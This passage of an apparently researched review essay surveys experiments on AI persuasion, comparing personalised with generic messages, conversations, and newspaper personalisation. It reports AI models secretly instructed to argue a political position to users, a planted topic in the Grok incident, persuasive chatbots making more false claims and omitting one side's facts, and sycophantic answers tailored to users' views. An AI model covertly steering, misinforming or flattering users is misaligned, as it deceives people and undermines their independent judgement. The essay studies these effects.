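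The choice of generic message matters just as much. The same tailoring would seem to add 1.5 points if it were measured against the weaker argument about shops. If the argument about lessons worked best on both groups, tailoring would add nothing.

Some experiments include a fourth group, who receive messages tailored to a false profile. If those messages persuade as well as correctly tailored ones, the personal data did not make the correctly tailored messages more persuasive.

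Many well-known results compare AI with human writers, which doesn't show whether tailoring a message makes it more persuasive. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that people chose AI-written adverts matched to their personality about as often as human-written ones, by 51.1 to 48.9 per cent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of the 12 comparisons used personalised messages.

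### The dispute of 2024

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across four studies, made up of seven sub-studies, these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. The sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total, or about 255 each on average, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

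A few months later, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, reported no advantage. Their web application took the demographic and political details that participants had just given and inserted them into a prompt for GPT-4, which wrote each person a message on the spot. Other participants got a generic message or one based on false details. The effects, in percentage points compared with a control group, were as follows:

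| Issue | Generic | Tailored | False profile | Tailoring gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 | +1.65 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 | −4.65 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 | −2.75 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.66 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 | −1.37 |

On China and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic one. They did best on digital privacy, but messages tailored to the wrong person did equally well on that issue. Each extra detail in the prompt added 0.13 points on average, which is indistinguishable from zero.

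The overall difference of −1.37 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from about −3.6 to +0.8 points. A large gain from this kind of tailoring is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons for their result. The strongest arguments for a policy may be about the policy itself, regardless of who is reading. GPT-4 may also have been inaccurate about what particular groups believe, or treated all Democrats, for example, as one typical Democrat and produced messages that put real Democrats off. People who got tailored messages were 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written them.

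Teeny and Matz replied in a letter, "We need to understand 'When' not 'If' generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion". They argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough, and that simple demographic facts, unlike the rich psychological characteristics in their own research, could be expected to produce a null result.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first point. Participants in their study hardly noticed the personalisation. Those with tailored messages were only about 4 points more likely to say that the text would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. The researchers find the second point puzzling, since party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and campaigns have such data. Psychological profiles are much harder to get. They add that, unlike several studies Teeny and Matz cited, theirs used a large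 randomised experiment, measured attitude change directly and tested many attributes.

Hackenburg and Margetts have the better argument about what campaigns could do in 2024. But Teeny and Matz are right that one model, one prompt and one kind of data cannot settle the matter, and Hackenburg and Margetts say they never claimed otherwise. Both sides therefore agree that the question is when tailoring works. Nobody can refute this position until someone specifies the conditions in advance. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (May 2026) makes a start with a framework for classifying studies by their design, including the source and type of personal information they use.

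### Debates with GPT-4

The messages in those experiments were one-way. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) point out that older targeting was limited by the work of profiling people and writing to each of them, and by the lack of dialogue. Language models might remove both limits. People in the experiment debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of their opponents had personal data about them. According to Meguellati and colleagues, GPT-4 with demographic details was more persuasive than a human opponent in roughly two thirds of trials.

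This result compares GPT-4 given data with a human, so it doesn't prove that tailoring works, although people tend to quote it as proof. GPT-4 might have beaten the human without any data. The gain from tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with data and GPT-4 without it. Hölbling and colleagues list only 300 participants for each of the two comparisons with humans, which is enough to reveal a large gain but too few to measure a small one.

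In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues ran two experiments to isolate the gain from personalising a message, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on school teaching with 1,819 (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", which asks people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. The researchers predicted that the effects would increase in that order.

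Neither tailoring nor conversation had a clear advantage. Most treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The experiments could reliably detect differences between treatments of about 1.5 points or more, so any gain from tailoring was probably smaller than that.

The experiment's design may have kept the gain low. Argyle and colleagues wanted the treatments to differ in presentation but not in the quality of their arguments. They had a model summarise the core argument of each text in a sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily across the four treatments. This makes the treatments easier to compare, but in the swimming-pool example, all of the gain came from giving parents and shopkeepers different arguments. If the model made much the same argument to everyone and changed only the presentation, the experiment tested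 a limited form of tailoring.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models set up to change their minds, and rated it again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The paper first reported 76,977 participants, but a correction in February 2026 revised that figure, so the number of conversations, more than 91,000, is a safer guide to the study's size.

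Some chatbots were given the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it in their prompt. Others were trained on user data, as described earlier, which added nine demographic and political details. Across all methods, personalisation increased the effect by 0.43 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without personalisation moved opinion by 8.5 points, so personalisation made them about 5 per cent more persuasive. No method added more than one point in any of the three studies.

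This fits the earlier null results. A gain of 0.43 points is within the range that Hackenburg and Margetts could not rule out, and well below what Argyle and colleagues could detect. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so Argyle and colleagues would have needed about twelve times as many people to detect a gain of 0.43 points instead of 1.5.

The 0.43 points measure what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person, because participants in the arm without personalisation still told the chatbot what they thought, and it could respond. A profile may add more to a one-way message, since two lines about a person probably contain little that would not come up in a nine-minute conversation.

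Several other changes made more difference than personal data:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to pre-train the model (estimated) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
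| Having a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |

These figures start from different baselines, so only their rough order is meaningful. The reward model added much less, 0.63 points, to models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. But it made a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore gain more by training a model to persuade people in general than by collecting data about each of them.

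GPT-4.5's written messages moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation was about 50% more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, found no advantage for conversation. One likely reason is that some of the exchanges in the American experiments lasted only seconds, and Argyle and colleagues caution that longer ones might have different results.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. These people were taking part in a paid survey, but an eight-week field experiment has looked at persuasion outside a paid survey.

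The choice of model matters too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The chatbots also had far more time, since the video lasted a minute at most. Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8. These results don't measure tailoring, and a change in the share of supporters isn't comparable with a change on a 100-point scale. Still, they suggest that choosing a model should be a higher priority for a persuader than deciding whose data to buy.

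### More facts, more of them wrong

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the persuasive conversations mostly contained many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. At that rate, personalisation had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than storytelling, appeals to a person's moral values, or any other strategy they tried. Argyle's motivational interviews may have done badly because the model gave no new information in them.

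More claims also meant more errors. Overall, a model with web search rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It was also more persuasive than the older version and about 13 points less accurate. Choosing replies with a reward model made the open-source models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

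The errors do not seem to be what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, and it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they also found no evidence that making more false claims increased persuasion. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes presumably runs out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could remove many of the errors without making the model much less persuasive, though nobody in these experiments showed how.

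They also estimated what would happen if a persuader combined the most effective model, prompt, training and personal data. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and nearly seven of them (30 per cent) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

Chen and colleagues, however, used the same instruction about facts and found no overall benefit. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but in the first experiment it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. The instruction therefore doesn't reliably make models more persuasive, though facts may still be what persuades people. A model may already use plenty of facts without being told to, and a prompt that demands more could make its replies tedious.

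David Rand, a senior author on the Science paper, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The news rewrites in Yu's experiment dropped facts by accident, but leaving out facts that favour the other side can help a chatbot persuade. Because each conversation is different, a chatbot may persuade two people of the same thing with different claims, some of them false. This happens even when the chatbot has no personal data, so a small gain from tailoring does not mean that people still have the same information.

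### Donation appeals and wrong profiles

Donating money is a tougher test of persuasion than changing an opinion, because people have to give something up. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave Americans a ten-cent bonus, showed them six short social media posts from cancer charities, and let them keep the money or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people had written the others. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some matched a quite different person. The tailoring used 24 profiles, so it targeted types of reader rather than individuals.

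In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts had no significant advantage over generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average. Generic and wrongly tailored posts were practically level, at 11.1 and 11.0 per cent.

The gain in the second experiment is about a quarter of a cent per post, averaged over human and AI writers. There is some reason to think it came from the human writers. The AI posts were the same ones as in the first experiment, where tailoring had not helped. The human writers were new, and this time each wrote for people like themselves and could win a bonus for raising the most money. However, the difference between the two kinds of writer was not statistically significant, so the data cannot confirm this explanation. All six charities also competed for the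 same ten cents, so a tailored post may have taken money from another post without making anyone more generous.

In the second experiment, readers rated AI posts as less persuasive when they were wrongly tailored. On a seven-point scale, wrongly tailored AI posts scored 4.55, compared with 4.93 for correctly tailored ones and 4.94 for generic ones. For human-written posts, tailoring made no significant difference to the ratings, whether right or wrong. GPT-4.5 may have tailored its posts more heavily than the human writers did, which would make its mistakes more obvious.

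Hackenburg and Margetts similarly found that messages written for a false profile moved opinion about half as much as generic ones. This matters for real campaigns because their data are often out of date. The experiments used what participants had just said about themselves, so they show what tailoring can do with nearly perfect information.

### Adjusting to a heartbeat

A model can also respond to things people don't say. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued aloud with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the model received these readings at every turn and was instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Participants did not know this until halfway through.

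On a scale from 1 to 7, people's attitudes moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side when it had the readings. That is about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 18. An entire conversation had a smaller effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. But this experiment had so few people that its estimate is too imprecise to compare with those from the larger experiments.

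It is also unclear whether the readings made the chatbot more persuasive. Wei and colleagues removed both the readings and the instruction to choose a tone from the comparison conversations, and they did not test the instruction with another person's readings. The chatbot also asked fewer questions with sensing on (68 per cent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent without sensing), so participants may simply have found a more assertive opponent harder to resist. In a preliminary test, judges could see the model adapting to emotion only when it had both the readings and the instruction, but that does not show that it had identified the emotion correctly.

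### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they compare tailored messages with different generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts called their generic message the "best message", and it was hard to beat. The same tailoring will show a larger gain when compared with a bland text or one that suits few people. A fair baseline is the best message that the same model can write for everybody.

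The studies also used different kinds of data. Matz and colleagues used psychological profiles, Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic and political facts, and Hackenburg and colleagues added people's own reasons for their opinions. Adding those reasons made little difference, even though they tell a persuader exactly what to argue against. This weakens the argument that richer data would produce a large gain, at least for political opinions. Personality may still matter more when people choose between phones or holidays.

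Results can also depend on which outcome researchers measure, even within a single experiment. Tailoring raised donations in Caffier's second experiment but did not make the AI posts seem more persuasive. When Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors, the chatbot's advantage in perceived persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear evidence that its advantage in changing attitudes also shrank. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness could also explain the lower ratings. People's judgement of how persuasive a message is may be a poor guide to its effect on them.

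An AI message written without personal data shifts political opinions by eight or nine points out of 100, and the best current estimate is that tailoring it to the reader adds about half a point. That estimate comes from models no newer than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and most of the other experiments used GPT-4 or older models. Hackenburg and Margetts expected later models to tailor messages better, which seems likely. But later models should also write better generic messages, so AI could become much more persuasive even if the gain from tailoring doesn't grow.

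## How far does AI persuasion reach people in ordinary use?

Researchers measured those shifts of eight or nine points in people they had paid to read a message or talk to a chatbot about politics. Outside a survey, an argument changes someone's mind only if it reaches them (delivery) and they find it convincing (acceptance). A survey experiment guarantees delivery, so it measures only acceptance.

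Suppose a conversation with an AI assistant would raise a resident's support for the swimming pool by 8 points, but only one resident in ten asks the assistant about council matters. Average support in the town would rise by 0.8 points. Doubling the conversation's effect would raise that to 1.6 points, while reaching three residents in ten instead would raise it to 2.4.

Many people fear that an AI company could quietly change its assistant's instructions to steer millions of users. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That was easy to notice, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler kind of steering in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

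### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez and colleagues built their own AI assistant and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another assistant could bring a summary of their preferences. After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Another 1,106 had the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

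The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs, money and automation. AI companies also have some interest in promoting it. The assistant's hidden instruction was to make the case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.

After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.069, and the result is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test. Weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any single week and no sign that the effect grew over time.

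The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hidden arguments did. Velez and colleagues also counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in an imaginary referendum. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, and the hidden arguments shifted it by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

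### Rarity is only part of the explanation

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-argument group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and economic conversation starters to the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the hidden-argument group had seen the assistant mention basic income at least once. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

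The mentions were also concentrated among certain users. People in this group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant brought up basic income in 3.4 per cent of those conversations. If those mentions had been spread randomly across conversations, about nine people in ten would have seen at least one. Presumably some people often talk to an assistant about money and work, and others hardly ever do.

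The 60 per cent includes conversations in which the assistant mentioned basic income without clearly arguing its assigned side. Counting only those in which it did, the hidden instruction raised the share of people who met the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by this share gives the estimated effect on the people the argument reached:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

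The calculation assumes that the instruction could affect people only through those conversations. If the argument had moved them as much as the open conversation did, the group's average would have been about 0.18. So the tenfold gap comes from both limited reach (a factor of about two) and a weaker effect on each person reached (a factor of about five).

The hidden arguments were short. The sentences naming basic income came to 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open conversation. Users were usually trying to do something else during the conversations with hidden arguments. Arguments against basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits.

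Timing probably matters too, because the survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people had last encountered a hidden argument weeks earlier. Among people who had talked about a relevant subject within a day of the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. That is twice the overall figure but well below 0.36, and these people were not a random sample.

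Participants with more exposure to persuasion didn't change their attitudes more either. The third whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. The two models that ran the assistant did persuade people in a separate survey experiment, where a single conversation moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

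### A hidden slant on a subject people were discussing

A pilot on the same platform complicates the conclusion that hidden persuasion is weak. Velez and colleagues randomly gave 4,423 users one of two assistants. One argued that social media is good for mental health and was told never to reveal its aim, and the other gave a balanced account. The researchers then paid people to discuss social media with the assistant.

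| What people experienced | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments, averaged over everyone assigned to them | 0.034 |
| The same, for people the argument reached | 0.07 |
| A directed discussion of social media with a secretly slanted assistant | 0.17 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

The effect in the pilot had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later, and by the final survey it was 0.03, no longer distinguishable from zero. The figures in the table are only roughly comparable because the issues and comparison groups differ. Velez and colleagues group the pilot with open persuasion because they told people what to talk about. But the assistant still hid its aim, so secrecy cannot be the main reason the arguments about basic income did so little. The researchers' view that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect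 therefore seems too strong. Slanting answers on subjects that users bring up themselves may be enough.

### What users noticed

Some users sensed that something was wrong. The hidden-argument group rated their assistant 0.12 standard deviations more biased, and 0.13 more likely to be trying to persuade them, than people with the ordinary assistant rated theirs. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend. These averages include people in the group who never came across basic income. The differences are small, but so was the persuasion, and a company that tried harder to persuade would presumably lose more users. By comparison, people rated the open conversation 1.28 standard deviations more biased than a chat about autumn.

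However, the hidden arguments did not measurably reduce people's trust in the assistant or the number of messages they sent. The weekly payment may have kept dissatisfied people from leaving, so the experiment can't show how many customers a real company would lose.

Velez and colleagues list reasons why persuasion in ordinary use could be weaker or stronger than what they measured. They tested one issue, chosen because opinions on it should be easy to move, and their payments and conversation starters created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. But they changed only the assistant's instructions. A company could also train its model to be more persuasive, or an outside group could supply it with slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month before the hidden arguments began, and they knew that a study might expose them to persuasive material. The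 researchers add that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

### How often people ask assistants about politics

How many chances a slanted assistant has to persuade people depends on what they ask it. On Velez's platform, immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from one week of September. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. Only 0.01 per cent, or roughly 25 conversations, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

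The share of conversations counted as political depends heavily on the definition. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data for April and May, puts politics at only about half a per cent of conversations, about the same as home furnishing. It counts each conversation under its main subject, whereas the 5.75 per cent figure includes any conversation that touched on politics. Only 3 per cent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20 per cent compared with states that voted later.

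Political use of Claude rose much more at the general election. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day. More than 5 per cent were specifically about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But for judicial races and ballot measures, which get little news coverage, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or to choose for them.

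These figures are shares of conversations, and the share of people who have such conversations could be larger or smaller. If 0.51 per cent of conversations, picked at random, were about elections, someone who had 80 conversations over two months would have about a one-in-three chance of discussing an election at least once. The real figure is probably lower, because people who follow politics have most of these conversations. Velez and colleagues add that these people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

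That last point applies less to obscure contests, where even people who follow politics may know nothing about the candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which ones best matched his values. Campaign strategists have noticed this habit, and some now publish more material online in forms that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points. A campaign can try to influence an assistant's answers this way without help from the assistant's company.

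There is some evidence that people without an existing opinion on an issue defer to an assistant easily. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about flood defences in a fictional city and showed them a budget that experts had recommended. An AI assistant then presented counterarguments. Most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, whether or not the assistant was warm in tone or drew on their work and hobbies. The plain, untailored assistant changed people's confidence in the experts the most. But the assistant encouraged every participant to reconsider, so some may have changed their answer just because it seemed expected. As in other survey experiments, participants were also certain to receive the counterarguments, which is not the case in ordinary use.

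### Does a familiar assistant have more influence?

People may trust an assistant they use every day more than an unfamiliar chatbot in a survey, especially if the assistant remembers them. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of repeated use (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One group used a chatbot that kept no information from earlier conversations, another used one that received summaries of them, and a third used one that had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire.

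Over the five days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not speed up the changes in closeness, competence or usefulness. After the first day, both personalised groups were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less willing to take advice than the group without personalisation, although the questionnaire group then partly caught up. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that first day, so its instructions to personalise must have put people off, rather than any use of their data.

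Among people who used the chatbot with a memory, the number of personal details in their messages grew faster than in the group without personalisation, though they did not report being more open. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore collect more personal information over time that it can use to tailor its replies.

The experiment was about relationships rather than politics, and the chatbot had no position to promote. Every group talked to a chatbot, so repeated use may not have caused the changes they shared. Still, if familiarity makes people more willing to take advice, short survey experiments could underestimate how persuasive an everyday assistant can be. In Velez's experiment, the hidden arguments moved people who had trusted the assistant beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and others by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

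### When people know that a campaign is using AI

A campaign does not control people's everyday AI assistants, so it has to contact voters itself, and voters may object. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that held a different position from theirs on that issue and wanted to talk to them. The campaign used either a human or an AI chatbot, and aimed either to inform or to persuade.

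People judged the chatbot more harshly on five of six measures in both countries. On seven-point scales, the use of AI lowered the acceptability of the contact by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, and worsened opinions of the organisation behind it by about half a point. An openly persuasive aim also lowered people's ratings, and did far more than the use of AI to make them feel that their freedom to hold their own opinion was under threat. The two objections did not reinforce each other, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that they would. In Britain, the extra objection to AI was often smaller when the campaign was openly trying to persuade.

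The sixth measure, whether people would take part in the conversation, matters most for reaching them. AI made no detectable difference to it in either country. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to the chatbot, perhaps because declining to argue with a machine is less awkward. So AI could reach some people whom human canvassers do not, even while it damages the campaign's reputation. However, participants only imagined being contacted, and they might respond differently to a real message from a chatbot.

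### Is the alarm premature?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and argued that people had overestimated generative AI's effect on the results and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their excerpt for the Reuters Institute, *Generative AI and elections*, gives several reasons, including that mass persuasion is generally difficult, AI microtargeting adds little, and the intended audience is hard to reach. The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports the last reason. Although the researchers controlled the assistant and had a favourable issue and eight weeks, four in ten users received no arguments.

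The opposing argument is that this obstacle will shrink as people use AI more. The online essay *Risks from AI persuasion* accepts that short exchanges with an untrusted source rarely change people in important ways. But it argues that friends and partners probably influence people far more, and that other persuaders are limited by how little personal time they have with each individual. AI systems could therefore have a large influence without being unusually persuasive, if people spend a lot of time with them. Surveys cited by Akbulut and colleagues suggest that around a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults already use AI every day.

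Political use also seems to be growing. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* cites Anthropic's figures for the 2024 American election, when election-related activity made up less than 0.5 per cent of use, rising to just over 1 per cent in the final weeks. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 5 per cent on Election Day in 2026, because they cover weeks rather than a single day and include use of software that other companies built on Claude. AI companies are also making their assistants more useful to voters. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now supplies registration deadlines and polling places directly.

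As people ask AI assistants more questions, a company, or anyone who can influence an assistant's sources, has more opportunities to slant the answers. This need not lead to more persuasion, since an assistant that answers fairly may help people reach their own conclusions. Velez's users had little more than one conversation a day, mostly about subjects other than politics, so the experiment is good evidence against the fear that brief, unrequested remarks will gradually change people's politics. It is much weaker evidence about a voter who asks about an unfamiliar judge the night before an election, because that voter has raised the subject, may have no opinion to overcome, and will vote before any effect has time to fade.

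Researchers have not measured how far a slanted answer would move such a voter. Testing this in a real contest could change the result, so they may have to use invented contests, like the one over flood defences in Yazan's experiment, or issues that are not on the ballot, such as basic income.

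## Where does the comparison between newspaper personalisation and AI persuasion fail?

Newspaper personalisation and AI persuasion work in similar ways. Both use information about one person to predict how that person will respond, and both produce a result that nobody else sees. One can also lead to the other in small steps. A publisher that ranks stories for each reader can then rewrite the headlines and later the articles, and an article rewritten to suit a reader's politics is not far from propaganda. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) calls personalised AI "a more radical individualization of media experience" than social media. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* predicts that societies will become "utterly incapable of making fruitful collective decisions" because people will no longer share an understanding of the world.

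Recommendation software narrowed people's reading only slightly, and the public agenda was becoming more diverse long before newspapers personalised anything. These findings are fairly reassuring about AI persuasion, but only where it works like newspaper personalisation. The two differ in several ways, and researchers have measured only some of these differences.

### Purpose

A recommendation system is meant to get readers to click, while a persuasive AI is meant to change their opinions. There is good evidence that this difference in purpose matters. It matters most in training, because a system gets better at whatever its developers reward. The software on the German news site learned to predict clicks. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built learned which replies would change minds, and it made open-source models more persuasive.

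However, many cases are mixed. Party newspapers tried to change or harden opinions, but gave all their readers the same text. Newspapers have also carried advertising, which is a form of persuasion, from the start. A company that wants people to keep using its AI assistant has a reason to let the assistant agree with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50 per cent more than other people did, and users trusted them more for it. Such an assistant leaves people's views unchanged or strengthens them, which is closer to the "Daily Me" than to a campaign. Advertising could bring the two purposes together. In the opinion column *Big Tech deploys Orwellian doublespeak to mask its democratic corrosion*, Lewis says that Meta has begun to use people's conversations with its chatbot to target adverts.

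The writer's purpose doesn't affect how much information readers have in common. If two neighbours get different accounts of the swimming pool, they have equally little in common whether the writer wanted to sell them subscriptions or collect their signatures.

### A choice of texts, or a new text

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalised language models as "adaptive not selective". It compares choosing among ready-made models to buying a suit off the rack, and a personalised model to a bespoke suit. Similarly, personalised selection gives readers existing articles, while per-reader rewriting tailors the text itself to each reader.

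Solid evidence supports this difference. In Yu's experiment, rewritten versions of one story lost different facts. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in commentary in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They gave 13 language models short news items on American policy questions and asked for an opinion on each. Some prompts also included a user's opinion or a description of the kind of voter the user was. A panel of three models, two of them from the 13, then judged the answers.

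When the model had no information about the user, 9 per cent of its answers left out one side's facts or arguments. This rose to 20 per cent when it had only the description of the user, and to 28 per cent when it had only the user's opinion. The news item was the same in every case. A recommendation system can hide an article from a reader, but it cannot remove one side's facts or arguments from the article.

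### Answering objections

A reader who doubts a newspaper article can write to the editor and perhaps see the letter in print a week later, while a chatbot replies at once. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation much more persuasive than a written message, but Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* also cites a study in which chatbots often outperformed paid professional debaters, but that study compared chatbots with people, so it doesn't show whether a conversation is more persuasive than an article.

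A conversation also changes what the model writes. In Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users described their views on abortion over four messages before asking any question. Two AI judges scored each reply from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Replies from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, moved further towards the user's side with each message. By the fourth, they averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones.

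Conversation can also work in the other direction. Users can press a chatbot for a direct answer, which newspaper readers cannot do with an article. Each time users did this with Grok on climate change, its answers moved 0.85 points towards the scientific consensus, on another ten-point scale.

Another difference is that a good objection or correction printed in a newspaper reaches other readers too, while only the person who raised a point with a chatbot finds out that it conceded. I know of no direct evidence for this difference.

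### What people tell a chatbot

Newspapers mostly learn about readers from clicks, and the German software needed about five visits before it did better than the editor. People tell a chatbot much more about themselves, and much faster. After users in Timoneda's experiment had stated their views and asked their question, all six AI systems could place them in the right order on a political scale.

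A system can also assume too much from a user's political group. In Fu's experiment, a description of the user's voter group alone shifted all 13 models' answers towards the position stereotypically associated with that group. Judges scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The gap between answers for right-leaning and left-leaning users ranged from 4.0 points for Mistral Small to 15.8 for Kimi K2.5. When a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5's answers still moved 6.9 points to the right, towards the group stereotype and away from the user's stated opinion.

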